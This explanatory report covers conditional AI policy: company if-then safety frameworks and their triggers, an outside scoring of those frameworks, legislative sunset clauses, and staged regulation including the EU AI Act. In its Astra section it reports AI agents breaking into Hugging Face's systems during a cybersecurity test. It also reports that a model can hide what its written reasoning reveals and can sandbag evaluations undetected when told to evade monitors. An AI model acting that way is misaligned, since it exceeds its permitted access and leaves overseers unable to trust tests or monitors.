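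Karnofsky also describes some practical benefits. Test designers can use the commitment to decide what to look for, and a company that forecasts its models' abilities can estimate when they will reach the trigger and plan when to hire people and build safeguards. If companies can sell powerful models only with strong safeguards, they also have a reason to compete on safety.

However, the argument applies to only one kind of disagreement. The two people must also agree that the capability would be dangerous, that the tests would find it and that the safeguards are worth adopting. Karnofsky concedes that no test can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the framework may never be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the drawbacks and benefits of an innovation in advance.

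The response also restricts some developers more than others. A company that keeps its weights private can add safeguards and keep selling the model, but users can remove safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so the same trigger might mean that a company that normally publishes its weights can't release the model. Karnofsky leaves open whether that would be worthwhile, since open models also have large benefits.

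If-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent. For harm that builds up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for problems and react. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets thresholds for a danger only if, among other things, its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual job losses, for example, would be a poor fit for such thresholds.

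Forecasts, red lines and general safety policies can look like if-then commitments. "By 2028 a model will be able to guide a novice through making a weapon" is a forecast, which may turn out wrong but doesn't commit anyone to act. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission is a red line, because no safeguard would make the copying acceptable. An if-then commitment, by contrast, lets the developer go ahead once the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's ban on using its products to manipulate political views is part of its general safety policy, because it applies to every model regardless of test results.

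### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models and were modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

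OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating, after safeguards, was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the rating was "high" or below. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" as triggers and listed possible safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards went with which level.

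At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with advice from governments where appropriate, and explain how it would stay within them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments set no common thresholds, so companies could keep the same promise with very different ones.

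More companies joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework, while six had promised one but not published it, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Laws in California and the European Union now build on these frameworks.

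### Triggers and responses in 2026

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July with OpenAI's framework of April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI now uses two levels, High and Critical.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | If a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them, keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | High, if a model gives novices meaningful help: strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
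| New chemical or biological weapons | If a model can replace the few experts able to design them, extend equally strong protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Critical, if a model helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | No trigger | High, if a model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets: as for known weapons, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help: halt, as above |
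| Automated AI research | If a model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress, log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and get outside review | High, if a model is like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher: strong security. Critical, if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024: halt, as above |
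| Sabotage by an AI system | If people rely heavily on a model that has the access and ability to do it, publish evidence about its behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | No trigger of its own |

Both companies measure some dangers against what was available in a fixed past year. OpenAI compares a novice's chances with those of someone using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for judging whether a team could do without rare experts. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, a series of small increases could add up to a large danger without ever setting off the trigger.

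The responses differ more than the triggers. The responses in Anthropic's column are its plans for itself. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but since February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause, it has not committed to following them on its own. It also says it can't yet give highly specific details of the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it recommends that developers present a strong argument for safety instead.

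OpenAI promises more at the Critical level, where it would halt, but the halt is a default that lasts only until the company specifies safeguards for Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet done so. The length of the halt therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI writes these safeguards and how strict it makes them.

OpenAI relies on human judgment, rather than a test score alone, to trigger its response. It first runs automated tests, each with a warning score that OpenAI chose in advance. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive tests, such as laboratory studies. The group recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. This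 process guards against a misleading test, but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has met its own trigger.

### An outside assessment

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks commit their companies to. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). One researcher first assessed a company's methods for finding, analysing and reducing risks, another assessed its governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Four areas count equally towards the total: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

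| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting thresholds | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

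The lowest score was 8 per cent, for the Canadian company Cohere. The last row shows the score a company would get by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion. That score is three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall is in things at least one company has already written down.

The scores in the thresholds column are the most worrying for a conditional plan. Even the combined best practice scores only 39 per cent there, compared with 75 per cent for governance. Companies have found it easier to say who will make decisions than to set the criteria for them. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development.

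These scores rate published documents, and a company may do more or less for safety than its documents say. A framework can also earn marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scoring also involves judgement. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the 2026 rewrite.

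### When the safeguards fell due

Developers have put safeguards in place for several triggers that they judged had been met or could not be ruled out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its tests had not shown that the model could help people with basic technical training make a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It later called such results a "zone of ambiguity".

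The safeguards include classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also employs red teams to look for new ways around the classifiers, pays outsiders who find them, and has tightened its security. Much of the work came before the trigger. Anthropic said that several teams, including security and red-teaming, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. It had published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before they took effect.

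Anthropic narrowed these safeguards in the same month that it activated them. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against, but a revision on 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor. It did carry out the response, but the safeguards protected against fewer kinds of thief than it had promised earlier.

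The AI research trigger led to a similar decision in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Publishing the report took far fewer resources than adding new security, so Anthropic had less to lose from a false alarm.

OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and further work with outside experts. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it has strengthened its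 safeguards against cyberattacks with each launch since.

In each case the company acted once it could no longer show through testing that a model was safely below the threshold. Under the earlier rule for setting a trigger, acting at that point is worthwhile if the harm is large enough compared with the cost of the safeguards.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

The most demanding case so far began on 7 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

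By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took control of the computer, and found a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

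OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work.

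OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives some figures for the delays and extra computing power involved. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted only on 28 August. Monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what running the monitored models required.

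The trigger was only one reason for these delays. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its research security partly because of that incident, so nobody can tell how much the test results alone would have slowed it down.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI carried out the response it had promised. Its framework called for it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls and let other work on Astra continue. That would be consistent with the framework if the new controls amounted to the missing standard. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August it was still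 saying that it would do so. It was deciding how to respond after the warning had come, which a conditional plan should avoid.

Some of the safeguards also have known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, which the monitors rely on. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often overall than its predecessor. But a model that can hide its abilities could also make the indicator unreliable, because the next trigger depends on the same kind of test.

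OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company has also begun to change the plan. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says it is working on a framework for this. The requirement would apply whatever the capability tests showed, so this part of the plan would become a fixed rule.

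## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A legislature can prepare for better evidence, without predicting what it will be, by putting a sunset clause in a law. The idea is as old as the United States Constitution, under which Congress can't fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton, quoted in *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), argued that this limit would force members of Congress to debate at least once every two years whether the country still needed an army, and then vote in front of their constituents.

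Several other clauses resemble a sunset clause. Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that makes AI developers pay for an outside audit of each new model.

- With a sunset clause, the duty ends on 1 January 2030 unless legislators renew it.
- With a review clause, somebody must report on the audits by that date, but the duty continues unless legislators change it.
- With a delayed start date, the duty begins on 1 January 2028, whether or not anyone is ready.
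- With a sunrise clause, the duty begins only when preparations are complete, for example when the state has hired enough people to check the audits.

An ordinary sunset clause does not specify what evidence would justify renewing the law or what should replace it if it has failed. A *conditional* sunset, which ends a law only if an evaluation comes out a certain way, is closer to a full conditional plan. However, Gangur (2025) notes in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* that scholars have debated conditional sunsets much less than ordinary ones.

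A date can sometimes substitute for evidence, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but two years without a disaster provide little evidence about a law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### The argument for an expiry date

The case for sunset clauses is that lawmakers who regulate something new will probably make mistakes, and those mistakes will last because repealing a law is hard. An expiry date makes the legislature review the law later, when legislators will know more.

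The first step is plausible for AI. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) point to bills in California and New York that tied some duties to the amount of computing power used in training. Lawmakers meant to cover only the very largest models, but many more have passed the limit or soon will. Gersen adds that people tend to overestimate risks that are new or recently in the news, and that a temporary law gives the alarm time to fade.

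In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, cites a study of 22 federal agencies that reviewed hundreds of their own rules and revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time. Frazier reasons that if expert agencies make mistakes so often, legislators probably do too. However, an agency may clarify a rule that was already sound, and an earlier round of reviews, covering more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006, led to very few changes.

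Early rules can also be too weak. If they are, their expiry removes what protection there is, and the sunset clause helps only if the legislature replaces them with stronger ones.

Mistaken laws are likely to last because, as Gersen points out, blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law. Frazier gives the example of a rule requiring American lorry drivers to put out warning triangles when they stop. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this, yet regulators had not approved the obvious substitute, warning lights on the vehicle. In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) argues that Congress would almost certainly have narrowed its 2001 authorisation of force against terrorists over time if the authorisation had contained a sunset clause.

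But inertia does not always keep a law in force. Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years, two years before it was due to expire, and Gersen doubts that legislatures often keep laws that plainly harm the public. Inertia matters most for laws whose faults are open to dispute, as they probably are for most early rules on AI.

The last two steps depend on how legislatures behave when the date arrives. A legislature that decides later has at least as much information as it did earlier, but may not use it. Gersen warns that legislators may think less carefully about a law because it is temporary, and Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information.

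Learning whether a law works also requires comparing places or firms it covers with others it doesn't. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives the example of a government that raises the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on some motorways, then compares traffic and air quality there with those on other roads. She finds that real legal experiments are often badly designed, cut short or poorly evaluated. In an earlier article, she describes a 1975 court case in which judges criticised the US Federal Power Commission for repeatedly extending an experiment without a meaningful review of its results.

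### Sunset reviews in the American states

American state governments have the most experience with sunset clauses. Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. Many of these laws close an agency or professional licensing board unless the legislature renews it, typically every four to twelve years. Before the vote, legislative staff or state auditors usually interview board members and people in the profession, review accounts and complaints, and recommend what to do.

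Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted the results in eleven states, mostly for years between 2005 and 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Nine other states | 152 | 11 | 7% |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio raises the total because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together carried out 48 reviews, none of which led to a termination. According to Gersen, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suspected that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would have repealed anyway.

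A review can be useful even when it ends in renewal. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five renewals without them, two abolitions and one postponed decision. After a review in 2002, for example, Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because too few people held licences to support it. The state still regulated them through a committee of its nursing board.

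The evidence on whether sunset reviews save money is mixed. One estimate put the savings from Texas's reviews at $783.7 million over 27 years, for a cost of $28.6 million. Yet a comparison of state budgets found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and states without. Baugus and Bose suggest that both results could be right if wasteful states were the most likely to adopt sunset laws and then became as efficient as the rest.

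The counts also don't measure whether the states ended the right things. Suppose two legislatures each review 100 laws, 40 of them bad, and each ends 18. The first ends 12 bad laws and 6 good ones, which is better than chance. The second lets laws lapse more or less at random, so it loses about 7 bad laws and 11 good ones.

### Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was a harder test of sunset clauses. It let the government ask a secret court to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Because the power was controversial, Congress gave it an expiry date. The dates below come from *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu 2021) and *The Virtue of Sunsets?* (Lynch 2017). Lynch was a senior lawyer for the House committee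 that handled the renewals.

| When Congress acted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | 31 December 2005 |
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 |
| February 2006 | March 2006 |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 |
| 2 June 2015, after a lapse of one day | 15 December 2019 |
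| December 2019 | 15 March 2020 |
| No renewal | Expired |

Congress renewed the power seven times in its first decade, four of them for about three months or less. The renewal of May 2011 suggests that little fresh thinking took place. Hours before the power was due to expire, the Senate put the extension into an unrelated bill on small businesses. The House passed it at 7:56 p.m., and President Obama, who was abroad, had it signed by machine.

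In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 was due to expire again two years later. It lapsed after ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed it with new limits.

Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* credits the reform to the leak and the sunset together. Lynch, who dislikes sunsets, agrees that they force Congress to legislate, and thinks the phone records programme might have survived intact without this one. The history supports both accounts, since Congress passed no such reform in the seven renewals before the leak, and the leak alone brought none for two years. In a conditional plan's terms, the sunset set a time for a decision, but until the leak most of Congress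 and the public lacked the indicator.

The last attempt to renew Section 215 failed. In March 2020 the House passed a three-year extension without committee or floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. But the House and Senate could not agree on wider reforms, so the section expired, and a year later they still had not revived it. Even after it expired, the government could keep using the power in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

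The same happened in 2026 to Section 702, a related power to collect foreigners' communications. In April the House rejected renewals of five years and of 18 months, so Congress extended the power for less than two weeks (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026), and then until 12 June. By that day another vote had failed and the power was about to lapse. McDaniel explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) that collection could still continue until a court's yearly approval ran out.

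Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, makes the stronger criticism that a sunset clause can help entrench a mistake. Legislators who worry about a harsh law accept it because it is temporary, and the review may then fail to correct it. The 2015 reform, passed after Berman wrote, is a partial exception, but it came fourteen years after the original law.

### Sunsets in AI law

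Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most of AI to the courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence and defective products. If legislators do act, they want every AI law to have a sunset, so that its supporters must show that it reduces risk. They would also require a later review of each law's effects, with the reviewer and the measures chosen in advance. Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators.

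They also recommend sunrise clauses, because an agency without experts can't check what developers submit to it. California's privacy agency, for instance, fell behind on writing its rules, and a court delayed their enforcement. But a sunrise clause lets opponents stop a law simply by refusing the agency the money to get ready. Ranchordás advises legislators to choose conditions that leave officials little discretion, such as a road safety test that driverless taxis must pass before a city admits them.

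Supporters of sunset clauses often add that the clauses make compromise easier. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested this by showing 1,639 American adults proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance, with or without a sunset. Adding a sunset did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators, who bargain with each other repeatedly, may behave differently from these members of the public.

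Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 with a sunset clause that would have ended it a year later. Among other things, the act required businesses to disclose their use of AI to customers who asked. In 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure rules. Supporters of sunset clauses hope legislators will revisit laws in this way, although Utah's legislature meets every year and could have made the same changes without a deadline.

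Congress, meanwhile, considered a temporary ban on enforcing state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a compromise in late June cut it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The moratorium shared the main weakness of a sunset clause, since it had an end date but no trigger that would let new evidence end it sooner. If a model had shown a dangerous capability in the second year, states would have had to wait for the ban to expire or for Congress to change it. Inertia would have helped keep the ban in place, as it does with outdated rules.

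### How long should a term be?

Ranchordás advises that a temporary rule should last long enough to produce meaningful results and its length should suit the pace of the industry, but these aims conflict for AI.

One rough measure of the pace is the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI models can complete, which has been doubling about every 3.6 months according to the evaluation group METR. The change over the life of a law is then

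change = 2^(term ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times during a two-year term, a roughly hundredfold increase. Models that can handle one-hour tasks when the law passes would then handle tasks of about two and a half working weeks when it expires. The table also shows the result if progress is half as fast.

| Term | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
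|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 10 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 300 times |
| 10 years | 10 billion times | 100,000 times |

The bottom rows are unreliable as forecasts, because no trend is certain to hold for that long. But they show how little anyone in 2025 could have known about the AI systems that states would face at the end of a five- or ten-year ban.

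A one-year term would let legislators revisit a rule before task length grew more than tenfold, but a year is too short to learn much. Suppose developers need six months to prepare for the audit law, the audits run for a year, an evaluator takes three months to report, and legislators need six months to pass a new bill. The shortest useful term is then 27 months, during which task length would grow about 180-fold. When the law expired, the evidence would be 15 months old on average, and would be about models that could handle tasks only about one-eighteenth as long as the newest models could.

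Some rules produce evidence faster than others. In 2015, Portland, Oregon, let the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft operate on a trial planned to last four months. The city was able to recommend permanent rules after about six months because every trip added to the evidence. A law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe may produce no comparable evidence in ten years, however well it works.

### The cost of short terms

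Shorter terms also discourage firms from investing. Ranchordás describes an American tax credit for renewable energy that came up for renewal every three years, although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Doubts about renewal slowed long-term investment.

AI developers would face a similar choice. Say a company could build a testing system for $3 million that would save it $1 million a year in fees to outside testers. If the law were certain to last five years, the company would build the system. If the law lasts two years and legislators may renew it once for two more, the expected saving in millions of dollars is 2 + 2r, where r is the probability of renewal. The company should build the system only if it thinks renewal is more likely than not.

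Sunset clauses also distort the evidence about how well a law works. Companies that expect the law to lapse will spend as little as they can on complying, so an evaluator will see worse results than a lasting law would have produced.

Each renewal also gives opponents a chance to end the law by blocking the new bill, without having to win a vote for repeal. If every renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a law with a five-year term has an 80 per cent chance of lasting a decade. A law with a two-year term has to survive four renewals, so its chance falls to 41 per cent. Frequent renewals are useful if the law is bad, but a good law faces the same odds unless legislators look at the evidence. In the earlier example of a government facing a possibly dangerous model, an accidental lapse would raise the expected loss from 20 to 40.

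Gersen points out that sunsets don't necessarily make legislation more expensive overall, because lobbyists spend less on fighting a law that will soon expire and shift their effort to the year of renewal. Legislators may gain from this, since a series of short deals can be worth more to them than one long one. That gives them a reason to keep a law temporary regardless of what they have learned about it.

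One remedy is to give parts of the same law different terms. Congress did this in March 2006, when it made most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers permanent and kept an expiry date on only three. In an AI law, a limit based on computing power could expire after a year, because it takes days to find out which models it now covers. The duty to commission audits could run for four or five years, since nobody can judge sooner whether audits prevent harm. The evaluator would still report every six months, and legislators or a regulator would need the power to change the duty before it expires if a report shows that it is already too weak.

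## Laws that tighten or relax in stages

With staged regulation, legislators write a law's future changes into it from the start, so nobody has to wait for an expiry date or pass a new bill each time. The steps can work in different ways:

- With an automatic step, the statute fixes both the trigger and the response. A law might require outside tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.
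- With a discretionary step, legislators let a regulator change the duties and tell it what to take into account. The regulator judges when the evidence is strong enough.
- With a staged release, a single product reaches more people, or works with less supervision, as its record grows. Drug companies test new medicines in this way, in trials of increasing size.

Automatic steps are harder to lobby against once the law has passed, but a badly chosen trigger stays in force until legislators correct it. A regulator can correct it sooner, though regulators may be slow, understaffed or too friendly with the companies they oversee. A staged release needs less foresight because it produces its own evidence, provided the harm would show up in a small trial.

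### Starting with a hundred patients

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how supervision of the AI loosens.

| Patients | What physicians do |
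|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Review the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample |

What the physicians can learn at each step depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If it makes a serious mistake with a share q of patients, the chance of seeing at least one among n patients is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the system makes one mistake per hundred patients, the physicians have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients and a 99 per cent chance in the first 500. At one mistake per thousand, the chances are only 10 per cent and 39 per cent. The physicians would almost certainly see a common fault before they moved to sampling, but would more likely than not miss a rare one. Missing a rare fault may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but it would not be for heart drugs.

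The steps protect patients only if officials will hold back the next one when physicians find too many mistakes, because a count of patients is not in itself evidence of safety.

The economic case for limited release is that it exposes few people to possible harm. Suppose an AI health adviser would bring each of a million people a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a harm of 4 if it isn't, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it isn't. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per person, so a regulator who had to choose between everyone and nobody should refuse to release it. Trying it on 10,000 people has an expected net harm of 5,000. If the trial reveals whether the adviser is safe, the other 990,000 people get it only if it is, an expected benefit of 693,000.

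In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied how to regulate an algorithm when nobody knows beforehand how much it will harm people other than its developer. They found that neither compulsory testing nor a regulator's approval is enough, because a developer that doesn't pay for the harm still has a reason to take more risk than society wants. If testing is cheap, compulsory tests combined with liability for the harm come close to the best outcome, even when the developer could not pay the damages in full.

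Limited release works less well for the sudden catastrophes discussed earlier. A trial with 500 users would reveal almost nothing about the risk that one person in ten million might use the model to make a weapon.

### Triggers and sliding scales

Automatic steps could cover much more than a single product. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now for several possible futures, with events determining which take effect.

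Some of these laws would form a decision tree. If AI destroyed jobs, one branch would provide extra unemployment benefits and raise taxes on the rich. If employment grew, another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. Other laws would have a single trigger. For example, once models reached a chosen benchmark, developers could no longer train them on research into human weaknesses such as herd behaviour. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, also suggests sliding scales, such as limits on children's use of AI that become stricter as evidence of harm grows.

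A sliding scale avoids a weakness of single thresholds. Suppose a law requires 30 days of outside testing for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer could avoid all 30 days by stopping just short. A law could instead require ten days for each tenfold increase above 10^25:

days of testing = 10 × log₁₀(operations ÷ 10^25)

A model trained with 10^26 operations would then need ten days, and one trained with 10^27 would need twenty. Using 1 per cent less computing power would save about an hour. But some responses can't be scaled this way, because a regulator either lets a company release a model or doesn't.

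Skladany argues that adaptive laws would also give AI companies stability, since they would know in advance how their duties could change. He considers developers' own if-then commitments promising but insufficient, because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide what is safe enough.

The proposal leaves the hardest choices open, including which benchmark to use and how many jobs must be lost to trigger a response. The decision trees could also become unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations. Legislators could instead write a separate rule for each indicator, but some responses might then conflict. For example, job losses could trigger a tax on AI companies while AI's benefits to schools trigger a subsidy to the same companies. Skladany adds that legislators could always amend the rules, which keeps them flexible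 but weakens the promise of stability.

### How the EU's AI Act adapts

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, combines automatic and discretionary steps. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

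A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

Computing power is a convenient indicator because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it measures danger only indirectly. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could match a model that had needed 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24, and the automatic rule would not cover the new model. Meanwhile, as chips got cheaper, many unremarkable models would exceed the threshold. A regulator would lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to cover only the most advanced models.

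The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can veto the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission holds these powers for five years at a time. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas powers under a sunset clause expire unless the legislature renews them.

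By the same procedure, the Commission can add to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. The new use must fall within the eight areas that the list already covers and be at least as risky as the uses on it. Adding a new area or a new ban requires new legislation. The Commission must review the list and the bans every year, and carry out wider reviews by 2028 and 2029 and every four years after that. At the pace described earlier, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about ten-thousandfold in four years.

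The EU also considered using a trigger to start legal duties for AI. The original law set August 2026 as the start for the listed high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. To comply, companies need technical standards that turn phrases like "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something they can measure, and the European standards bodies were late in writing them. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or twelve months after for products. Without that confirmation, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

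Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and kept the final dates. Under the agreement their negotiators reached in May 2026, the duties start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

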